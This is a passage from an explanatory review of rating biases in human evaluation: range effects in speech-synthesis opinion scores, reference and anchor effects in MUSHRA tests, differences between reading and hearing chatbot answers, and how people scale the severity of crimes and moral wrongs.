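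R and F both increase with quality, so in this theory the other items in a set can change the distance between two outputs' scores but not their order. From the range effect alone, a ten-point difference in quality adds 0.2 to the score in the wide set and 0.67 in the narrow one. Listeners should therefore separate similar systems more easily when the test doesn't include much worse ones.

According to *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, if people judged items only by rank, every set would have the same average score, however good its items were. If the range matters too, people should be more satisfied on average with a set of mostly good items and a few bad ones than with the reverse. The paper cites support for the theory that both rank and range matter from judgements of drinks, wages and personalities.

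Raters seem to adapt to a set quickly. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, had 27 people sort numbers into five ordered categories, one at a time, in sets of 30. After only five numbers, people were already using the categories differently for different kinds of set. The number of items they had put in a category by then correlated at 0.38 to 0.62 with the number after all 30. But the 30 include the first five, and this overlap would produce a correlation of about 0.41 even if every choice were independent, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. When 26 other people sorted arcs of a circle, the correlations were 0.62 to 0.76, which is better evidence that early choices persist. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that each set influenced the next, although the experimenters told people whenever the numbers were about to change. Practice items that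 cover the full range of quality would be a sensible way to start a rating session.

The other items in a set influence some judgements more than others. McDougall, Reppa and Taylor (2022), in *Nudge and bias in subjective ratings?*, ran six experiments in which 444 people rated computer icons and signs from 1 to 7. In one experiment, one group began with 60 icons rated appealing in a pilot study (mean 4.73), and another began with 60 rated unappealing (mean 1.66). The two groups' average ratings did not differ significantly. Each group then saw the other set, without being told of any change, and their ratings quickly moved far apart. Ratings of visual complexity followed the same pattern.

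But when people rated how pleasant an icon's subject was, or how well the icon matched its meaning, they gave the good and bad sets clearly different scores from the start. McDougall and colleagues think these judgements are steadier because they depend on learned associations. For example, a tsunami is unpleasant whatever the other icons show. If AI outputs work the same way, ratings of how natural a voice sounds should depend more on the rest of the test than ratings of whether a sentence conveys the intended meaning do.

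### Narrowing the field of speech systems

Range-equalizing bias is the tendency of raters to spread their scores over the whole scale regardless of how good the items are. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) tested for it in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started with the BVCC ratings, in which listeners had judged 187 systems from more than a decade of speech synthesis in one large test. They sorted the systems by mean opinion score and repeatedly kept roughly the best half until 11 remained, five of which were recordings of natural speech.

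Two hundred new listeners, all native English speakers, then each took part in only one of four new tests. Listeners rated the quality of each voice from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Each test used 32 of the original 38 clips from every system it included.

| Test | Systems | Ratings per system | Largest fall in MOS | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original, top 11 |
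|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 187 | 304 | | 2 | |
| Best half | 93 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Best quarter | 46 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| Best eighth | 23 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| Best 11 | 11 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s. They still gave more high scores than low ones, so they seem to have kept some standard from outside the test.

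The worst of the 11 systems, an entry from a 2011 competition, fell the most, by 1.28 points. The systems that ranked low in each test generally fell furthest, while the score for a professional audiobook reader's voice rose by 0.15. Stricter listeners would have lowered all the scores, so strictness alone can't explain this pattern.

Luck could have contributed, but it would explain very little of a 1.28-point drop. Choosing the systems with the highest scores also selects some that were overrated the first time, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspected that this had happened with the system that fell the most. But individual ratings in BVCC have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the standard error of a system's average over 304 ratings is only about 0.07.

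The evidence that a narrower field reveals more differences is weaker. Among the top 11 systems, the number of pairs that differed significantly rose from 2 to 25, out of a possible 55. But in the new tests this count rose along with the number of ratings per system, and it stayed at 25 in the last step, when the field narrowed but the number of ratings didn't change. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that listeners may already have found every difference they could hear by then. The best comparison is between the original test, which found 2 significant pairs, and the test of the best half, which found 11 with fewer than half as many ratings per system. More data can't explain that increase, though the two tests had different listeners.

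The rank correlation was only 0.31 because systems that had not differed significantly in the original test changed places, not because listeners reversed clear preferences. Only two pairs among the top 11 systems had differed significantly in that test, and both kept their order.

Adding better systems has the opposite effect. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study that took three systems from a 2013 competition and tested them again alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but their scores fell by a full point, and a difference between two of them was no longer significant.

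### What fixed references can and cannot do

A common remedy is to give all raters the same examples of good and bad quality. In a MUSHRA test, listeners hear several versions of the same clip on one page and rate each from 0 to 100. A labelled reference, usually the original recording, shows them what high quality sounds like. The versions they rate include an unlabelled copy of the reference and at least one anchor, a deliberately degraded version that marks a lower point on the scale.

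References can make tests more stable and more sensitive. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) tested codecs, programs that compress speech. Listeners heard only one codec at a time, always with the same reference and anchor, so the other codecs couldn't affect its score. In a test of four in-house codecs, the results were within 0.53 points of a standard MUSHRA test. With four high-quality codecs and a better anchor, ordinary category ratings could not separate codecs next to each other in the ranking, while both kinds of MUSHRA test found finer differences. A constant reference item also seems to have improved agreement among people who rated chatbot replies.

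Scores from the standard MUSHRA test, which Lechler and Balić treated as correct, also depend on which systems are included. Cooper and Yamagishi cite experiments in which scores changed with the proportion of good and bad samples, even with the same anchors. Balyka and Zielinski examined this in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (2025), using more than 120 untrained listeners and two sets with heavily skewed quality levels. The uneven spread of quality distorted the scale more than its verbal labels did. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because a reference and an anchor can fix the ends of the range but not an output's rank between them.

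A test by Varadhan and colleagues fits the same explanation. They added a strong new system and a duplicate of an old one to their Hindi test. The three original systems kept their order, and their scores changed by less than two points. The new system was better than the original three but scored below the human reference, so it didn't extend the range.

The choice of anchor also affects scores. Schinkel-Bielefeld found that when the anchor's quality changed, expert listeners shifted their scale by up to 60 percent of the change. If one laboratory's anchor is five points better than another's, their scores for the other items could therefore differ by up to three points. Lechler and Balić found that a better anchor lowered the codecs' scores. In their one-at-a-time test, the codec Stablecodec scored below the codec ESC with the poorer anchor but above it with the better one, a reversal they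 could not fully explain.

Calling a clip an "anchor" can change how people rate it. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025) trained two groups of eight students on the same sounds, but only one group's instructor called some of them anchors. In the later test, that group scored the anchors more than ten points lower when they stood out as anchors than when they appeared among similar-sounding clips. The other group's scores were mostly consistent. The groups were small, but the students who learned the word were just as good at identifying the reference and grading the other clips, so the label seems to have changed how they used the scale rather than what they heard.

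A labelled reference can also lower the scores of very good systems. In Tamil, listeners who compared the best system with the human recordings slightly preferred the system, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to 3, but in the MUSHRA test the system scored 71 and the recordings 85. Varadhan and colleagues suspected that listeners were marking speech down for differing from the reference, even when it sounded equally good. When they removed the labelled reference but kept the hidden copy, the system scored 77 and the recordings 79. In Hindi, the gap shrank from 17 points to 8.

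That penalty is appropriate for a codec, which should reproduce the original recording exactly, but less so for a speech synthesiser, which can read a sentence well in many ways. A chatbot can also answer a question well in many ways, so raters who see a labelled reference answer might mark down a different answer that is just as good.

### Comparing scores across years

Google's speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 had a published mean opinion score of 4.53 in 2018, but later studies gave it 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different listeners, sentences, training data, software and rating-scale steps. Range-equalizing bias could still explain part of the decline if researchers kept testing Tacotron 2 against better systems.

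The same bias could hide real progress. Suppose a company has raters compare each new voice with its competitors, and their ratings follow range-frequency theory with w = 0.5. In the first year, the company's voice has a quality of 60 and is at the 60th percentile of a set that runs from 20 to 80. Two years later, its new voice has a quality of 80 but is at the 50th percentile of a set that runs from 60 to 90.

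| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the company's voice | 60 | 80 |
| Position in the range, R | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rank, F | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The voice improved by 20 points, but its score fell. If the company had included its old voice in the second test, that voice would have come last with a score of 1, and the improvement would have been obvious.

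Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, advise researchers to put rival systems in their own listening test instead of quoting scores from other papers, because mean opinion scores from separate tests can't be meaningfully compared. Verbal labels on the scale don't solve this problem. Zielinski (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, argues that such tests always give relative results, and that researchers shouldn't conclude that a system is "good" because its score is next to that word on the scale.

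Systems' scores can change by different amounts from one test to another, so retesting a few old systems doesn't let a researcher convert all the old scores by adding a constant. In Cooper and Yamagishi's narrowest test, one system lost 1.28 points while another gained 0.15. Retesting several old systems of different quality would let a researcher estimate how much the scale had stretched or shrunk as well as how far it had moved. Developers need to keep samples of their systems' outputs for this, since an old model may no longer be available.

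Raters' expectations also change outside the test. Lechler and Balić note that the quality people call "excellent" changes as they hear better systems. The people who rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset in late 2023 had far less experience with good chatbots than raters have now. The same replies might receive lower scores today, even if they were rated on the same slider and alongside the same other replies.

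This problem can arise within the training data for a model that predicts ratings. If developers combined the original BVCC ratings with those from Cooper and Yamagishi's narrowest test, the same clips from the 2011 system would have averages more than a point apart. If the model's input didn't identify which test each rating came from, the difference would act as noise in training, and the model would probably predict a score in between.

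## Do people rate an output differently when they hear, read or see it?

Researchers who train speech models often convert already-rated written answers to audio and assume that the ratings still apply. The ratings carry over only if output modality, the form in which an answer reaches the rater, makes no difference. Testing this means changing the output modality while keeping the way people give their ratings the same. If readers used a slider and listeners squeezed a handle, as in cross-modality matching, a difference in ratings could come from either the output modality or the rating method.

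### The same answers, read and heard

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people use a slider to rate chatbot answers that they either read or heard. They took 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset, each with two answers, and had a speech synthesiser read the answers aloud in one neutral voice. They randomly assigned half of 106 people in the United States to read the answers and half to hear them. Twelve failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person rated the answers to 20 prompts, so every answer received about nine ratings from readers and nine from listeners.

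Both groups read the earlier conversation as text and then received the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer on PRISM's hidden-number slider, from 1 to 100, then chose the better one or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once but could replay it, just as readers could reread.

| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, one rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| ICC, average of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |
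| Average gap between the two scores when a rater chose a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Estimated effect of length on the score | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Average time per prompt (seconds) | 79 | 136 |

Neither difference in ICC was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for one rater and 0.12 for the average), so ratings of spoken answers seem to be about as repeatable as ratings of written ones, but they take much longer to collect.

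Listeners also gave higher scores than readers. Compared with the original PRISM participants, who rated answers in their own conversations, the listeners scored answers 7.3 points higher on average. The new readers scored them 0.4 points higher, which was not a significant difference. This gives no sign that readers have become harder to please since 2023, but the new readers were different people judging strangers' conversations, so two changes could have cancelled out.

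### Score gaps, length and order

When people chose a winner, the median gap between their slider ratings of the two answers was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers. Developers who convert ratings into wins and ties would discard at least half of the listeners' stated preferences if they treated every gap of 20 points or less as a tie.

Part of the difference is scale-use bias: listeners spread their scores over a narrower range. Broukhim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. In two sets of 30 prompts, the listeners' gaps were 29 and 43 percent smaller than the readers' in raw points, but 21 percent smaller in both sets after the correction.

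Longer answers scored higher with both readers and listeners, and the effect was about 40 percent larger for readers. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.045). Readers may rely more on length as a sign of quality because, unlike listeners, they can see at a glance that an answer is long. Some of the longer answers may also have been better.

Both groups favoured the answer they received second, by an estimated 2.6 points, with no significant difference between modalities. The bias seems to come from receiving the answers one after the other, not from sound. Varying the order between raters cancels the bias in the averages, but it still affects each person's choice.

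### Did readers and listeners prefer different answers?

For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues averaged each answer's ratings within each group and called the higher-scoring answer the winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.31). Two groups of readers would also disagree sometimes, because an average of nine ratings is noisy and many pairs of answers are close in quality, so the result doesn't show that modality reverses people's preferences on nearly half of all prompts.

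We can estimate how often. Suppose that the gaps between the two answers' average scores roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that the gaps from two groups have a correlation of r. Then

chance of the same winner = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the gaps were as reliable as the readers' average scores for single answers, r would be 0.74, and two groups of readers would agree on 76 percent of prompts. The true agreement is probably lower, because some prompts lead to two good answers and others to two bad ones, which raises the ICC but doesn't help readers choose between the answers in a pair.

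Broukhim and colleagues measured the noise directly on 30 of the prompts by repeatedly splitting each group at random. Two halves of the readers agreed on only 54 percent of winners, and two halves of the listeners on 56 percent. Doubling the size of the groups would raise the readers' figure to about 58 percent, according to the formula above and the Spearman-Brown formula. But these 30 prompts were harder than most, since the ICC for the readers' averages was 0.45 on them and 0.74 on the full set. So two groups of readers would probably agree on the winner for 58 to 76 percent of all 100 prompts.

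The observed 53 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is clearly below 76 percent but compatible with 58 percent. The count of matching winners therefore can't show by itself that modality changed anyone's preference.

A statistical model of the individual ratings provides better evidence. It uses the difference between each person's scores for the two answers to a prompt, and estimates the effect of modality alongside the variation between raters. The model fitted significantly better (p < 0.001) when the effect of modality could vary between prompts, and the standard deviation of that effect was 12.9 points. For example, if readers preferred answer A by 8 points and hearing the answers shifted the gap by 13 points towards B, listeners would prefer B by 5.

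A difference in how widely the two groups spread their scores probably explains little of this variation. Such a difference would change the gaps between answers without changing any winner. On the 30 prompts, once rater noise is removed, the answers' scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 points for listeners and 7.7 for readers. Stretching one scale to match the other would shift a typical gap by about 4 points, not 13.

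Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only prompts on which both groups had a clear favourite. Either noise or a modest effect of modality would produce this pattern, because both mainly reverse close results. Still, the pattern suggests that hearing an answer seldom overturns a strong preference.

One exception was a prompt asking for an interesting fact about fish. Readers gave an average of 82 to an answer with three facts and 48 to an answer with one, while listeners gave them 58 and 91. One listener complained that the longer answer "went off course". This was the most extreme result among the 100 prompts, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The difference between the two answers' scores shifted by 67 points between readers and listeners, and rater noise would give that shift a standard error of only about 14. Another exception was an answer in which a chatbot recommended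 something to watch and then added an irrelevant invented dialogue. Readers could skip the dialogue and gave the answer 68, against 66 for its rival, while listeners couldn't skip it and gave the two answers 34 and 75.

The two groups also disagreed more on prompts that made sense only in light of the earlier conversation. They chose different winners on 68 percent of these 40 prompts but on only 35 percent of the others. The 35 percent is within the range we would expect from two groups of readers. Noise pulls disagreement towards 50 percent but not above it, and coin tosses would produce a figure as high as 68 percent for 40 prompts only about once in fifty times. Broukhim and colleagues found that prompt type did not significantly predict the effect of modality, so the result for context needs repeating. Modality probably does change the winner on some prompts, but on fewer than the raw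 count of 47 suggests.

### Other voices and spoken conversations

The listeners had read the earlier conversation and then heard the answers in a rather flat voice. Broukhim and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with new listeners to test whether either of these conditions explained the smaller gaps between scores. Each experiment used 30 of the original prompts, and the table includes the original groups' results for the same prompts.

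| Experiment | Condition | Average gap when a rater chose a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Text | 41.4 |
| | Original voice | 29.3 |
| | Male voice from the same synthesiser | 28.1 |
| | Female voice from another synthesiser | 26.1 |
| | More expressive voice (Chatterbox) | 36.7 |
| Earlier conversation | Text throughout | 31.9 |
| | Read, with spoken answers | 19.0 |
| | Heard in one voice | 16.5 |
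| | Heard in two voices | 29.1 |

The gaps stayed small with two of the three new voices. With the third, Chatterbox, whose pitch varied almost twice as much as the original voice's, the gap was closer to the readers'. But the difference between Chatterbox and the original voice was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chatterbox also spoke faster, at 200 words a minute instead of 158, so expressiveness may not be the cause.

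When the user and the chatbot had different voices, the gap was almost as large as for text. It was significantly larger than with one voice (p = 0.015), but 10 of the 22 people in the one-voice group hardly varied their scores, which automatically shrinks the gap. When Broukhim and colleagues removed the faster half of that group, the gap was 19.6, about the same as when people read the earlier conversation. They conclude that using one voice explains part of the difference between readers and listeners, and that listening itself explains the rest. The evidence that using one voice matters is weaker, because it relies on Chatterbox and on a comparison with an inattentive group.

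Listeners judge the voice in a mean opinion score test, but here it was supposed to be irrelevant. Still, listeners who rated a clip's sound quality one standard deviation higher also rated its content about 7.8 points higher. A pleasant voice may have made the answers seem better, or people who liked an answer may have rated its sound more generously. Adjusting for sound quality did not remove the effects of length and order.

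### Answers written for the page

The PRISM chatbots wrote their answers to be read, and a voice assistant might phrase its answers differently. In an earlier study, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 80 everyday requests. People judged the answers as text and as synthetic speech on three-point scales. Each person did both tasks, in random order.

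| Criterion (0 to 2) | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Right amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Right length | 1.70 | 1.44 |

The last three criteria scored significantly lower in audio, mostly because the answers were too long and contained too much. The first three did not differ significantly, but their scores were so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly have shown a difference.

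Complaints about length do not necessarily conflict with the higher scores that listeners gave to longer PRISM answers. Cho and colleagues asked directly whether the length was right, and compared each answer with another form of the same answer. In the PRISM experiment, longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more useful information.

Cho and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write for speech, with simple sentences and no lists. This cut its average answer from 182 words to about 40 or fewer, and the new answers won or tied 88 percent of the time when people listened to both versions. The experiment with PRISM answers therefore applies to written datasets converted to audio, as its authors acknowledge, and may not hold for assistants that write for speech. That experiment also excluded offensive material, so its results don't cover ratings of harmful speech. In *Ready to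 Speak* (2026), listeners rate differently worded answers in one constant voice. This can show which wording suits speech, but not whether readers would prefer the same wording, since nobody rates the answers as text.

Modality can also change how well people use an answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), more than 500 crowd workers accepted or rejected a program's answers to factual questions. Half the answers were wrong, and some workers also received evidence from Wikipedia. Listeners were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when the evidence was a single sentence, while readers did better with a whole passage, which took 30 to 40 seconds to hear. Because every worker made the same kind of choice, and each choice was either correct or incorrect, the result can't be due to different uses of a rating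 scale.

Differences on individual items may partly average out when researchers rank whole systems. Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, had crowd workers rate translations from ten sources against a written reference on a slider from 0 to 100. One group read the translations and another heard them. Most sources moved by only one or two places between the rankings, although a different source came first. A human translator's work came last in both.

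The audio test also found a slightly larger number of significant differences between sources, which Ul Haq and colleagues attribute to the richness of speech. But about 5,300 audio ratings passed the quality checks, compared with 4,600 text ratings, and the larger sample could also explain the extra differences.

### Words and pictures

The effect of modality is harder to isolate with pictures than with speech. A speech synthesiser can read exactly the same words aloud, but a photograph of a dog shows a breed, a colour and a background that the word "dog" doesn't specify.

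Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs was more similar, with pairs made of words, pictures or a mixture. They compared these choices with those of embedding models, which represent words and pictures as lists of numbers so that a program can calculate their similarity. Five models that handle both forms matched people's choices on 59 to 64 percent of picture comparisons and 52 to 56 percent of mixed ones, and matched them least often on words. The models may represent pictures better than words, so this result doesn't show that people judge the two differently. The figures for mixed comparisons are less certain because each comparison received only 1.4 human judgements on average, against nine or ten for the others.

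The study reports agreement between people only for all the forms combined. Kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.06 for comparisons with two judges and 0.08 for those with three. Most of the comparisons with two or three judges were probably mixed, because the others usually had more judges. A better test would have separate groups judge the same comparisons as words and as pictures. A second word group would show how much disagreement comes from noise. The study's word and picture versions were built from the same set of pairs, so the existing data might support part of this test.

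## Can people say how much worse one harm is than another?

A rater who grades an AI output for harm has to judge how bad a wrong is, as well as how good the text or speech is. Psychologists and criminologists have long asked people to compare wrongs. In 1927 Louis Thurstone gave students many pairs of crimes and asked which crime in each pair was more serious. In the 1960s researchers began asking people how many times as serious one crime was as another.

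### The seriousness of crimes

Crime statistics usually count offences, so ten murders and 90 bicycle thefts come to the same total as 100 bicycle thefts. In *The measurement of delinquency*, Sellin and Wolfgang (1964) wanted an index of juvenile crime that gave worse offences more weight. Nearly 800 people in Philadelphia rated the offences, including university students, juvenile court judges and police officers who dealt with young offenders. For magnitude estimation, raters scored offences against a reference offence with a score of 10.

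Sellin and Wolfgang turned the results into weights for the elements of an offence, such as these:

| Element | Weight |
|---|---|
| Forced entry to a building | 1 |
| Theft of less than $10 | 1 |
| Theft of $251 to $2,000 | 3 |
| Theft of more than $80,000 | 7 |
| Victim with minor injuries | 1 |
| Victim admitted to hospital | 7 |
| Victim killed | 26 |

The score for an event is the sum of its weights. If a burglar forces a door, steals $500 and puts the owner in hospital, the event scores 1 + 3 + 7 = 11.

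Other criminologists soon took up the method. Normandeau repeated part of the study in *The Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal* (1966), and Akman and Normandeau derived a Canadian index in *Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada* (1968). In *Judged seriousness of crime in New Zealand*, 115 residents of Christchurch gave magnitude estimates for 25 crimes. Their scores for crimes given as labels correlated highly with those for crimes described in a short story, so the results didn't depend much on the wording.

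High correlations show that people order crimes in much the same way, but can't confirm the ratios. If one city's scores were the square roots of another's, the logarithms of the two sets would still correlate perfectly, even though the ratios would differ.

Psychologists have also applied cross-modality matching to 22 crimes and their punishments. The judged seriousness of the crime and the judged severity of the punishment both grew as the square root of the prison term. A crime that earns four years in prison would therefore seem twice as serious as one that earns one year, and the longer sentence would seem twice as severe. This suggests that people follow a similar rule when they assign numbers to crimes and to punishments. But the agreement wouldn't reveal a distortion that affects both equally, because it would cancel out, as it does when people match lights to sounds.

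### Adding offences together

Sellin and Wolfgang's index also assumes that the seriousness of separate harms can be added together. By their weights, 26 assaults that each leave one person with minor injuries are as serious as a killing. Stealing $5 from each of eight people scores 8, while stealing $100,000 at once scores 7.

Even accurate ratio judgements wouldn't justify adding the scores together. Two 10-centimetre rods laid end to end look about as long as one 20-centimetre rod, so adding lengths matches what people see. But a rater who scores one burglary at 10 hasn't said that two burglaries are as bad as one crime scored at 20, so researchers have to check that separately.

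In 1977, the National Survey of Crime Severity asked about 60,000 Americans to judge the severity of crimes. Their scores suggest that ratings can be a poor measure of how much worse one harm is than another. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* lists scores of 35 for a fatal stabbing and 70 for a bomb that kills 20 people. The bombing scored only twice as high as one stabbing, although 20 separate stabbings would add up to 700. The raters may have compressed their numbers for the worst crimes, or they may have been judging the attacker's wickedness, which needn't double when the number of victims doubles.

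The effect of quantity also depends on the kind of wrong. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people's judgements of harms such as violence changed greatly with the amount or frequency, but their judgements of purity violations (acts condemned as disgusting or degrading) changed much less. A single rule for adding up offences would therefore misrepresent at least one of them.

Some people may also reject the idea that enough small harms can equal a large one. They may think, for example, that no number of pinpricks is as bad as one case of torture. This is a consistent ordering, but no choice of positive, finite weights can represent it. If a pinprick has weight w and torture has weight W, more than W/w pinpricks add up to more than the torture. Studies in which people donate no more to help many victims than a few are weak evidence that this view is a failure to grasp large numbers. Center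 for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that those studies vary the number of victims with the same affliction, so they provide little evidence about how mild discomfort compares with extreme suffering.

A judgement of harm can also include blame. Ames and Fiske found that people judged identical harms to be worse when someone had caused them on purpose, even when they estimated the damage in money and had an incentive to be accurate. A rater asked only about severity may therefore give a higher number because the harm was intentional.

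### A prank and a war crime

Most moral psychologists use category ratings or sliders with verbal labels, such as "not at all wrong" and "extremely wrong", rather than asking for ratios. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (Chituc, Crockett and Scholl, 2026) reports nine experiments showing that these labels can mislead badly. On labelled scales, people rated a humiliating prank as immoral as, or even more immoral than, a war crime involving murder. The result disappeared when people used magnitude estimation with an explicit moral benchmark (a reference item).

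Chituc (2025) explains that labelled ratings showed the war crime to be worse only when the same people judged both scenarios, while magnitude estimates did so whether people judged the two together or separately. Chituc compares the labels to everyday adjectives, since someone who says they have a small house and a big dog isn't claiming that the dog is larger than the house.

Michael Birnbaum had shown the same problem in 1999. He asked one group of people how large the number 9 is and another group how large 221 is, and the average rating for 9 was higher. Presumably people compared 9 with other single digits and 221 with much larger numbers.

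An invented example shows how this could happen with wrongs. Suppose everyone agrees that the prank has a severity of 20 and the war crime 80. People who read about the prank compare it with other pranks, which range from 0 to 25, while those who read about the war crime compare it with other war crimes, which range from 60 to 100. If they rate each act by its position in its range, as range-frequency theory says they partly do, the prank scores higher.

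| | Prank | War crime |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 20 | 80 |
| Range of similar acts | 0 to 25 | 60 to 100 |
| Position in that range | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Magnitude estimate, if an assault with a severity of 40 is called 10 | 5 | 20 |

Ratings are least trustworthy when different groups judge different items. People who judge both a prank and a war crime can compare one with the other. If two randomly assigned groups judge the same act, they will probably compare it with similar things. But if one group judges only the prank and the other only the war crime, the groups will have different comparisons in mind, and neither random assignment nor a larger sample will remove that difference. Large evaluations of AI outputs often divide the items among raters, so their harm ratings are open to this error when the items are very different.

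Some comparisons of this kind work. In an experiment in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, Geiser, Silver and Small asked people to choose a punishment from 0 to 10 for each of two famous men accused of sexual misconduct. People who judged the comedian Louis CK first gave him an average of 4.9, while people who judged the film producer Harvey Weinstein first gave him 7.6. These first answers put the cases in the expected order even though they came from different groups. Both cases were well known and involved the same kind of wrong, so people probably had similar comparisons in mind.

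Chituc and colleagues also examined moral luck, the tendency to judge people by results they couldn't control. For example, two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child who runs into the road. Philosophers disagree about whether the unlucky driver did anything worse. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery question the common assumption that people judge the two differently, and ask separately about wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, 80 people judged both a lucky and an unlucky person, and the effect of luck depended on whether they were rating wrongness, blame or punishment.

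The choice of scale seems to matter too. Chituc and colleagues report that using magnitude estimation instead of a labelled scale led to essentially the opposite conclusion from a recent study of moral luck. The prank experiments suggest how this could happen. People who read only about the driver who got home safely may compare that driver with other careless drivers, while people who read about the death may compare the driver with killers. A real effect of luck could then disappear from the ratings.

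Labelled scales can also hide an effect because the steps between the categories aren't equal. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reanalyses the ratings from a study by Kupfer and colleagues, who had found no significant difference in how much a wrongdoer's intent matters for different kinds of wrong. The difference became significant with an ordinal model. Such a model can't fix the comparison between the prank and the war crime, though, because the ratings don't show that the two groups meant different things by "extremely wrong".

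### Ratio instructions and reference items

Magnitude estimation differs from a labelled scale in two ways that might explain the improvement. People judge in ratios, and they can all use the same reference item. Comparing a labelled scale with magnitude estimation that uses a shared reference item changes both at once, so the comparison alone can't show which change removed the error.

Asking people for ratios would not be enough if each person rated only one item. If people choose their own starting numbers, someone who reads only about the prank might rate it 50, and someone who reads only about the war crime might rate it 10. Neither number can be interpreted until the rater judges a second item. The usual correction for people's different units can't help, because with one judgement per person it would set every score to zero.

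The reference item might be enough without the ratio instruction. Chituc's account of the results supports this, because labelled ratings did separate the prank from the war crime when people judged both. Nobody asked them for ratios, but they could compare the two scenarios. They may also have wanted their two answers to look consistent, which isn't a concern for someone who judges only one scenario.

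Researchers can put reference items on an ordinary scale too. The 151 students in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* rated wrongness from 0 to 100 on a scale marked with six crimes, including a noise disturbance at 1, a fatal stabbing at 35 and the bomb at 70. A student who gave a prank 50 would be rating it as more wrong than a fatal stabbing, which few people would do. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of harmful requests to AI systems, the 0 to 100 scale has an example at each end.

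A direct test would need to use both a labelled scale and magnitude estimation, each with and without a reference item. In every condition, one group would judge only the prank and another only the war crime. If the reference item makes the difference, both formats should show the war crime as worse when they include it. Magnitude estimation might still help with extreme wrongs, because raters can always give a higher number. On the students' scale, all wrongs worse than a bomb that kills 20 people have to fit into the last 30 points.

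Reference items can also hide differences between groups. If people in one country condemn every wrong twice as strongly as people in another, they will condemn the reference item twice as strongly too, so the ratios will be the same in both countries.

Labelled scales can hide a real difference between groups, or create a false one, if the groups understand the labels differently. Women had reported more intense anger than men on such scales, but "very intense" may mean something stronger to a group that feels anger more intensely. In *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling*, Chituc and Scholl (2025) therefore also used a general Labeled Magnitude Scale, on which people compare a feeling with the strongest experience of any kind they can imagine. Across four experiments, women again reported more intense anger on the labelled scales, but the difference disappeared on the general scale.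 A weakness of the general scale is that it assumes men and women imagine equally strong experiences.

### Judging up and judging down

People distinguish less between two wrongs when they judge the worse one first. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. Participants readily condemned a worse act more strongly after judging a milder one, but when they judged the worse act first, they often condemned both equally.

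In the earlier experiment by Geiser and colleagues, 1,168 people each judged both Louis CK and Weinstein. The results show how large the effect was for these two men.

| Judged first | Louis CK | Weinstein | Gap | Gave both the same punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis CK | 4.9 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Weinstein | 5.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 17% |

Judging Weinstein first made the gap 28 percent smaller. Most of the change came from the milder case, whose punishment rose by 0.6 points, while Weinstein's fell by 0.2. This fits the idea that people avoid moving from a harsher punishment to a lighter one.

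Geiser and colleagues also found the effect on a scale with no fixed top, when people chose prison sentences in years, both for different injuries and for different numbers of victims. It appeared again in an experiment where people gave no numbers. In that experiment, 593 people saw two cases together, such as a drunk driver who killed three people and one who killed one. Those asked which driver deserved less punishment were more likely to call for equal punishment than those asked which deserved more. Both groups saw the same cases side by side, so neither memory nor a rater's habits with numbers can easily explain the difference.

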